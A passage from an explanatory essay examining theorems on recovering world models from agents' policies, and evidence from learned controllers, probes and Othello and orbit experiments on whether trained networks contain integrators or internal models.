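They also hope to use the procedure to extract models of environments that people don't understand. That is harder to justify because the premise is difficult to check there. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, and calculating that policy's success rate usually requires the transition probabilities. An observer who tested the agent by running it could also count how often feeding worked. The theorem is more convincing as a claim about what a competent agent has learned than as a way to learn about the world from that agent.

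### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at depth 1, where its denominator is zero. To find out whether this is a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied myopic agents, which are optimal at goals they must reach with their first action but may fail at anything longer. They proved that such an agent's policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. All policies are then equally good at immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't infer the probabilities from a policy. In the two-button environment, a myopic agent that wants to get from 9 to 10 presses feed. The observer can infer that feeding is at least as likely to work as draining, but the chance that feeding works could be 0.7 or 0.07. The observer can learn more from longer goals because the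 agent has to compare a chance of success with a number the observer has chosen.

### Agents that are good at only some goals

Real agents are uneven in their competence, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this matters for the competence assumption. They show that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 at some depth, unless the policy is optimal. This can happen because small mistakes add up. For example, an agent whose chance of achieving each sub-goal is 99% of the best possible has only 37% of the best possible chance of achieving 100 independent sub-goals in sequence.

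This result weakens one conclusion that Richens and colleagues draw from their theorem, that even an agent with a failure rate close to 1 must have a highly accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent that kept the same failure rate at every depth would be very unusual. The theorem itself still holds at any fixed depth.

Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent violates their assumption. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still worked fairly well. With questions up to depth 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000.

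These agents, however, had a world model by design. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to choose its actions. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model that is known to be there, even from an agent with serious gaps in its abilities, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one. For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth of the questions from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031. Beyond a certain depth, the observer was probably recovering the agents' own estimates almost exactly, including their mistakes.

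Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time. Someone who uses an agent to shop online may need it to predict what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but not what every other link does. They require competence only on goals whose best success rate depends on a single transition. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.01 and 100 attempts, their bound on the error is 0.007, compared with 0.046 from the formula above. With δ = 0.2, theirs is worse, at 0.078 compared with 0.051, because part of it does not shrink as the goals get deeper. Their algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of an environment only where that probability is already known.

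### Agents that act at random

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random, as many trained agents do. The observer now compares how likely the agent is to press each button first and finds the point where the more likely button changes.

This requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for its first press would have at least half the best success rate on every such question, and its choices would reveal nothing. With N attempts, the error is at most

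√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For P = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, this comes to 0.081, compared with 0.051 for a deterministic agent. Acting at random therefore hides some of what an agent has learned, but not all of it.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for deterministic agents. The observer can ask the agent to choose between one run of successes and one run of failures, instead of between "at most k" and "more than k", which combines a huge number of sequences. In the two-button environment, a single failure has probability 0.3, three successes in a row 0.343, and four in a row 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that P is between 0.682 and 0.724.

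The error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n with longer runs, but these require more of the agent than the word "simpler" suggests. Thirty successes in a row have a chance of about 1 in 44,000, and nine failures in a row about 1 in 51,000, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to choose the thirty successes. Few training methods would reward an agent for choosing correctly here, because it would almost never succeed either way. But in the original questions, the better option always has a chance of at least one half.

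### Agents that can't see everything

An agent's observations in a partially observable environment may not identify the current state. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies holds here too, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

The proof depends on the goals referring to the true states and having no deadline. After its first press, the agent can press buttons at random and will eventually make all its attempts to feed at 9, without knowing it has. Only the first press requires knowledge, because it depends on which option is more likely. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make it false.

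It also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, as they do when an agent is trained on goals it can check for itself. When every state looks the same, the transition probabilities don't affect whether the agent achieves such goals, so even an optimal agent need not know them. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes more progress by asking which past experiences the agent's memory must keep apart, a less demanding goal than recovering the hidden probabilities. The agent bets on what it would observe after a series of actions. The theorem assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average, where regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other wins 20%, choosing the wrong side gives a regret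 of 0.75. An average regret of 0.03 on such bets therefore means that the agent chooses wrongly at most 4% of the time.

The two settled copies of the numerical loop from the first section, with d = 0 and d = −4, show what this implies for memory. Suppose the agent must bet on whether y would fall below 8 if the action were fixed at 10. In the first copy y would stay at 10, and in the second it would fall to 6. An agent with the same memory in both copies makes the same bet in both, or randomizes with the same probabilities, so its average regret is one half. Any agent that does better must have different memories in the two copies. A similar conclusion followed from perfect adaptation in the first section, but this argument holds even if the agent makes frequent mistakes.

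The conclusion covers only what the bets test, so the agent need not remember d if no bet depends on it. Nayebi makes this point about representation theorems in general. Nayebi also proves that knowing every transition probability exactly is not generally enough to work out what a different action would have led to on one particular occasion.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that aren't told which task or environment they face. They see only their own history, so whatever they know about their situation must be in their memory. The paper therefore studies the relation between histories and memory instead of the one between tasks and policies.

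### Recovering information without finding a mechanism

The following table compares these results with Sontag's theorem from the second section.

| Result | Tasks or disturbances | Exactness required | What it establishes | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sontag's nonlinear theorem | Every disturbance from a chosen signal generator, with one regulated quantity | Exact return to the set point | A subsystem that reproduces the disturbances | In the equations, after a change of coordinates |
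| *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | A varied set of problems, revealed after the regulator has stored its data | Optimal decisions and minimal storage | The probabilities of the system's states | In the stored information, in any encoding |
| Richens and colleagues | Goals up to a chosen depth | A limited failure rate on every goal tested | Transition probabilities, within a bound | In the policy |
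| Nayebi, for partly hidden environments | A chosen family of bets | Low average regret | Differences between memories | Somewhere in the memory |

Sontag's theorem requires exact performance, but of only one kind of behaviour. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows for failure, but it applies only to agents that accept instructions, and a bacterium can't be asked to choose between two goals.

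Their conclusions have a similar limit. The integral loop and the feedforward circuit in the second section respond identically from rest, so applying Sontag's linear argument to either gives the same integrator. Suppose one agent stores the number 0.7 and calculates the odds whenever it receives a question, while another has a list of questions with the right button next to each. They give the same answers, so the observer recovers 0.7 from both, although no component of the second stores it. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

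Sontag's theorem proves somewhat more about the inside of the system. It shows that the system contains a subsystem with its own state and its own law of motion, although the subsystem's variables may be mixtures of physical quantities. In the theorem about agents, the observer calculates the table of transition probabilities from the agent's answers, and the theorem does not show that the agent has a state corresponding to those probabilities.

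There is a good argument that "contains" should mean only that the information can be recovered. A compressed photograph contains a picture, although no part of the file looks like one and a viewer needs software to see it. The usual worry is that the interpreter supplies the information, as with Thobani's rock, where someone who already knows the waves has to sort the rock's states. Richens and colleagues' procedure avoids this. It starts without the transition probabilities and works the same way for every agent that meets the assumptions, so the numbers it returns must come from the policy. The agent also acts on this information, since each answer is a choice that affects its chance of success. And if two physical arrangements produce the same choices in every situation, it is hard to see why only one should count as knowing how the environment works.

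This argument works for questions about what an agent has learned, but it doesn't help predict how the agent will behave after something inside it changes. Suppose the feed button wears out and works only 40% of the time, and someone retrains both agents on questions with 100 attempts. The first agent replaces 0.7 with 0.4, so it also answers questions with 50 attempts correctly, switching at 20 successes. The second corrects only the entries it was retrained on, so it still switches at 35 on questions with 50 attempts. The two agents had the same policy before the retraining, so no theorem about policies could have distinguished them.

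An agent with a wide range of abilities probably can't rely on a list of answers, because Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and the list would soon exceed any possible memory. The agent must then use a shared method for many goals, which makes the first design more plausible than the second. But a network could have one method for short goals and another for long ones, each with its own version of the 0.7, and retraining might correct only one of them.

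## Do trained networks contain the structure that their competence suggests?

The theorems of Cifuentes and others concern what an observer can recover by questioning an agent from outside, but someone who has the trained network can also examine its internal activity. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, and an experimenter can record any unit's activity, overwrite it and see how the output changes. A biologist can do this for only a few molecules in a yeast cell. Networks should therefore be a good place to check predictions about internal structure, but experimenters have looked for predicted structures more often than they have tested whether a network uses them.

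### Controllers without memory

The closest parallel to an adapting cell is a controller trained to hold a quantity steady against constant disturbances. Engineers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. There is little evidence on whether this training produces integral action, and most of it comes from engineers who noticed a lasting error and added an integrator themselves.

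Many learned controllers can't contain an integrator, because their networks have no memory. Such a network computes its action from its current readings alone, so if its only input is the error, it is a more flexible proportional controller. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of this kind in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and the plasma drifts up or down unless a coil pushes it back. The policy received only the plasma's vertical displacement and set the coil's voltage.

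Xing and colleagues trained it on a simulation of one plasma discharge and tested it on a simulation of another, so the plant differed between training and testing. The plasma had to rise by 50 mm, stay there for a while and return. For comparison, they tested the operators' PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller calculated from a mathematical model of the plant. The scores below are the error summed over the test, with later errors given more weight, so lower is better.

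| Controller | Without an integrator | With an integrator |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 96.07 | 9.20 |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 3.06 |
| PID | – | 6.67 |

Without an integrator, the LQR held the plasma at the wrong height, as we would expect from the first section when a plant changes. The learned policy did much better, perhaps because it responded steeply to the present error, as does the switch-like controller that rivals the integrator in yeast. Adding an integrator to the policy still cut its error score by more than three quarters. However, this result comes from one policy on one simulated discharge, and the score includes periods when the target was moving, so it doesn't measure the lasting error separately.

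A lasting error can have causes other than a missing integrator. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned controller for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, with a classical controller that responds to errors in position and speed. Neither had an integrator. After careful tuning of both, the learned controller recovered faster at first, but the classical one ended up closer to the target. Imprecision could explain the learned controller's larger final error. In the numerical loop, a proportional controller with a gain of 9 and a standing action of 10.1 instead of 10 settles at 10.01 even if d is 0. To find out whether a controller lacks an integrator, an experimenter has to vary the constant disturbance and see whether the error varies with it.

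### An integrator made from the last action

A network without memory can integrate if it receives its own previous action as an input. In the fourth section, the rule for an integrator in discrete time was

new z = old z + K(10 − y)

and here z is just the action. The network doesn't need to store anything, because its last action comes back to it as a reading.

Perfect adaptation then depends on the weight the network gives its old action. Suppose y settles between readings, K is 0.25, and the network multiplies the old action's distance from 10 by this weight before adding the correction. After d drops to −4, y settles at 10 if the weight is 1, at 9.85 if it is 0.99, and at 8.86 if it is 0.9. Any weight below 1 gives a leaky integrator. Training would have to find a weight of exactly 1, and how strongly it favors that value depends on the reward.

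| Penalty on the error | Penalty for an error of 0.04, as a share of the penalty for an error of 4 |
|---|---|
| Square of the error | 1/10,000 |
| Size of the error | 1/100 |
| Square root of the error | 1/10 |

Under a squared penalty, a policy that has removed 99% of the error gains almost nothing by removing the rest. In the simulated evolution of circuits, selection similarly weakened near perfect adaptation. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) addresses this problem for learned policies by adding an integral term.

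*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that controlled the roll and pitch of a small unmanned aircraft and had inputs it could use to integrate error. These inputs covered the last ten time steps and included the network's own previous commands, the current errors and a running total of each error. The running total decayed by 1% per step, which at the control rate used halved the contribution of a past error in under one and a half seconds. The reward was the same for any error of up to 3 degrees, so reducing a small error to zero did not directly increase it.

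In simulation, the policy learned to use the running totals and showed no consistent lasting error. In real flight, it had a lasting error of about the same size each time, always on the same side of the target. Bøhn and colleagues tried a total that didn't decay, one that decayed more slowly, a separate integrator with learned gains, different rewards, and disturbances during training. Some of these reduced the error, but none removed it. Estimating the error from outside the policy and shifting the target by that amount did work, and they suggest using an integrator in an outer loop to do this.

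The comparison with an ordinary PID controller was slightly uneven. The aircraft was damaged after the PID flights and repaired before the learned policy flew the same test. The repair changed the commands needed for level flight, but such a change is a step disturbance, which integral action should overcome.

Bøhn and colleagues also changed the policy's inputs one at a time and recorded its commands. This is the most direct test of learned integral action in any of these controllers.

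| Input changed | Response of the learned policy | Response of the PID controller |
|---|---|---|
| Roll error | 1.268 | 1.630 |
| Pitch error | −3.320 | −1.081 |
| Accumulated roll error | −0.005 | 0.052 |
| Accumulated pitch error | 0.006 | −0.052 |

The policy responds to present errors in the same direction as the PID controller. Near level flight, its response to accumulated error is about a tenth as strong and goes in the wrong direction. Bøhn and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these two small values, because the reversal covers only a narrow range and the response changes shape outside it. They suspect that the larger errors of real flight saturated the network, so that accumulated error lost its effect. Whatever the cause, the engineers could not tell how the network would use its integrator on a real aircraft from the fact that it had one among its inputs or from how well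 it flew in simulation.

Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, placed the integrator after the network. They gave the network an extra output for each action, summed that output over time, and included the total in the action. This design stored the total exactly, so the network only had to learn what to add to it. They trained 550 controllers with this integrator and 550 without it to hold the voltage of a simulated power grid steady. They then tested the best of each group under 20 constant loads, ignoring the first fifth of each period to let the voltage settle.

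The score was the average square root of the error, as a fraction of a limit value. The best controller without an integrator scored 0.0528, the best with one scored 0.0273, and a classical proportional-integral controller scored 0.0276. The classical controller removes the lasting error from a constant load by design, so its score probably consists mostly of measurement noise. If so, the learned controller with the integrator had almost no lasting error, while the one without it still had some.

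However, these were the best of 550, and the integrator made training less reliable. In a second task, controlling the current in an electric motor, the typical controller did slightly better without the integrator, though the best one again had it. A network given an exact place to store the correction may therefore not learn to use it well.

Designers still add this kind of structure. *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) explicitly targets steady-state error. In *WAND* (2026), a separate network estimates the wind from a quadrotor's recent motion and passes the estimate to the policy. *DOB-Net* (2019) used a network with memory, but chose the design because it resembles a disturbance observer, a standard engineering device for estimating outside forces. These successes show that such structure helps, but they are no evidence that training would have produced it unaided.

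### Does a network with memory learn to integrate?

Recurrent networks pass a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next, so training could build an integrator inside them. Weber and colleagues avoided recurrent networks in 2022 because they were hard to combine with the best training methods of the time. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) got around this difficulty by first training a separate memoryless policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then training one recurrent policy to imitate all of them. The recurrent policy has only 2,084 parameters and a hidden state of 16 numbers. It never receives the weight or motor strength of the quadrotor it controls, so it has to infer whatever it needs from the flight.

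This policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. In one test, the experimenters rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor. They report that the quadrotor adapted quickly and did not stay below its target height. The added weight was a step disturbance, and the quadrotor apparently recovered from it fully, although no designer had put an integrator in the policy.

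Eschmann and colleagues then used a probe, a small separate model that predicts a quantity from a network's activity. It predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio, the motors' maximum thrust divided by the quadrotor's weight, from a weighted sum of the 16 hidden numbers. On flights not used to fit the probe, its predictions accounted for 94.9% of the variation in the ratio, and they improved during each flight. Eschmann and colleagues call this implicit system identification because they never trained the network to output the ratio.

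A plain integrator would pass the same test. In the numerical loop, z rests at 10g − d, where g is the drain rate. Suppose an experimenter collects many copies of the loop in which g and d vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. A probe that predicts g from z would account for 94% of the variation in g, because g happens to cause most of the variation in the correction that z stores. Similarly, a quadrotor with a lower thrust-to-weight ratio has to run its motors closer to their maximum to hover. The hidden state could therefore store the required motor command, and a probe could recover the ratio from that.

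An experimenter could tell these possibilities apart by pulling one quadrotor down with a string and adding weight to another until both need the same command to hover. An integrator would settle at the same value in both cases, but a network that identifies the system should distinguish them, since the heavier quadrotor accelerates less for the same change in thrust.

Another test is to freeze the hidden state and then add the weight. If the hidden state stores the correction, the quadrotor should stay too low. But this policy also receives its previous motor commands and could store a correction there, so the experimenter would have to freeze that input too.

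One result counts against an exact integrator. The policy was trained on thrust-to-weight ratios no higher than 5. On a simulated quadrotor with a ratio of about 12, it remained stable but made substantial errors in height, and it tracked excellently again when the experimenters limited the ratio to 5. The numerical integral loop, by contrast, returned to its set point after the drain rate doubled. If the height errors persisted while the target height was constant, the network had learned a correction that works over its training range, rather than one that keeps changing until the error is zero.

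The evidence is clearer that networks use memory when the task requires it. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) compared quadrotor policies trained with and without reliable velocity readings. Using errors at later steps to train what a policy stores in memory helped only when those readings were unreliable. With velocity hidden, a policy without memory had an error 107% higher than the full policy's, while a policy that had memory but wasn't trained this way had an error 34% higher. This result fits the earlier argument from the two copies of the loop, but it concerns velocity, which keeps changing, rather than a constant disturbance. Removing memory also shows only that the policy needs to store something, not what it stores.

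Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, make a more specific prediction about hidden states. They argue mathematically that the hidden state of a recurrent policy acts as the co-state, a quantity from optimal control theory that measures how much a small change in each part of the system's state would alter the total future cost. In their experiments, hidden states contained information about the co-state beyond what a weighted sum of the environment's variables could supply. This comparison is useful because a probe might otherwise recover only the network's input. However, these networks were trained with an extra penalty that pushed the hidden state towards the co-state. The penalty also improved performance on difficult walking tasks, so the structure is useful, but the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

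### From decoding to intervention

The best-known case for rich internal structure comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict legal moves from lists of previous moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues reasoned that it might keep track of the board anyway, since the board determines which moves are legal. Their probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong in a network with random weights.

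They then changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and checked which moves the network predicted. Over 1,000 such changes, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have been looking up a memorised game. The experiment showed that the network used the board information the probe had decoded, because changing that information changed the output as the experimenters had predicted.

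The first probes had to be nonlinear because weighted sums could not recover the disc colours well. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that weighted sums were enough if the probe tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The network represented discs relative to that player, so the variables for a given colour switched every turn. The first probes had used the wrong coordinates. Someone looking for the integrator in the feedforward circuit would miss it for a similar reason if they examined x and y separately.

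Belief-state geometry is a case where theory specified the coordinates in advance. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, each on sequences of symbols produced by a machine with hidden states. An ideal observer who knows the machine would track the probabilities of those states by Bayesian filtering. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each belief about a machine with three hidden states is a point in a triangle. For one of the machines, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that the network's activity would contain this fractal, and they recovered it with a linear fit.

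That prediction is much more detailed than "the network stores something about the hidden state", and it was correct. It also went beyond the network's immediate output, because two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ about later ones. The main objection is that decoding the beliefs from the network's activity doesn't show that the network uses them. Good prediction over long sequences requires information that separates these beliefs, so some function of the activity had to recover them, though it is surprising that a linear function was enough. To show that the network computes with the pattern, an experimenter would have to move the activity from one point in the triangle to another and check that later predictions follow the new belief.

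Both networks also had to be accurate over a wide range of inputs. The Othello network was trained on huge numbers of random legal games, and the small transformers on long samples of everything their machines could produce. In contrast, Bøhn and colleagues' policy earned full reward even with errors of up to 3 degrees.

### Retraining as a test

In the last section, retraining distinguished an agent that stored a probability from one that looked up its answers in a list. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to test foundation models, which are networks trained on a large body of data so that others can adapt them to new tasks. Their "inductive bias probe" requires no access to individual units. It repeatedly adapts a model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model, then compares the functions the network learns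 from these few examples with the functions the world model allows.

In one case, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. It could have done this by calculating the gravitational force from the masses and distances, or by continuing the curve through each planet's earlier positions, as astronomers did before Newton. When the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law. They concluded that the network relied on shortcuts suited to its original task.

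Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they adapted networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one. This need not contradict Li and colleagues' interventions, because the two methods measure different things. Li and colleagues used a large amount of data to train a probe to match patterns of activity to boards, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested which distinctions a network picks up easily from a small sample. Information can be present in a network, and even affect its output, without being in a form that new tasks can readily use.

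The Othello result also fits what the task demands. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, so a player who could remember only one thing would have to remember the board. But a transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every turn. Like the controller in the last section that kept its entire recording, it doesn't have to summarise the past.

Retraining changes the network, and the test will miss an existing calculation of force if a few examples aren't enough to connect it to a new output. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a network contains no Newtonian mechanics at all. It is much weaker against the claim that accurate orbits don't guarantee correct forces on a new task, which is the claim that matters for prediction.

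### The same output from different parts

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared networks that had the same output but very different histories. Each network took the coordinates of a point and returned its brightness, so that the points together made a picture, such as a skull. One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the pictures they found interesting and let the program vary them. The researchers trained another set of the same shape by standard gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the error, until these networks produced almost exactly the same pictures.

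Kumar and colleagues tested the difference by changing one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, some weights controlled meaningful features, such as one that opened and closed the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. They call the first kind of organisation "unified and factored" and the second "fractured and entangled".

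Kumar and colleagues' result resembles the earlier comparison between the integral loop and the feedforward circuit, which responded identically from rest until one link weakened. The networks' outputs match at every point they had to draw, so no test of the picture could have revealed the difference in their internal structure. The main objection is that the task is narrow. A network trained to draw one skull never has to draw it with its mouth open, so nothing in training rewards a separate control for the mouth. A network trained on thousands of faces might need one, and experiments on small networks can't settle whether large models are fractured in the same way. The experiment does show that a network can produce perfect output without having orderly parts.

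Neuroscientists had an earlier dispute of this kind over grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a triangular lattice. Many think these cells help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements. In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, trained recurrent networks on path integration and found units with grid-like patterns of activity. This suggested that the task explains why brains have grid cells.

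In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Most learned path integration, but grid-like units were uncommon unless the experimenters encoded position in particular ways in the target output. Sorscher and colleagues replied that these conditions were not arbitrary, because a mathematical theory predicts which of them lead to grids.

Both sides could be right about their own claim. Any network that tracks its position on a flat surface by path integration, without another source of information about that position, has to store two numbers, just as a controller has to store one number for a constant disturbance. The task doesn't determine how the units represent the two numbers, so predicting grids requires further assumptions about the output and about which patterns of activity the units can produce. Sorscher and colleagues state such assumptions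 in their theory, and experiments on animals are needed to test whether the brain meets them.
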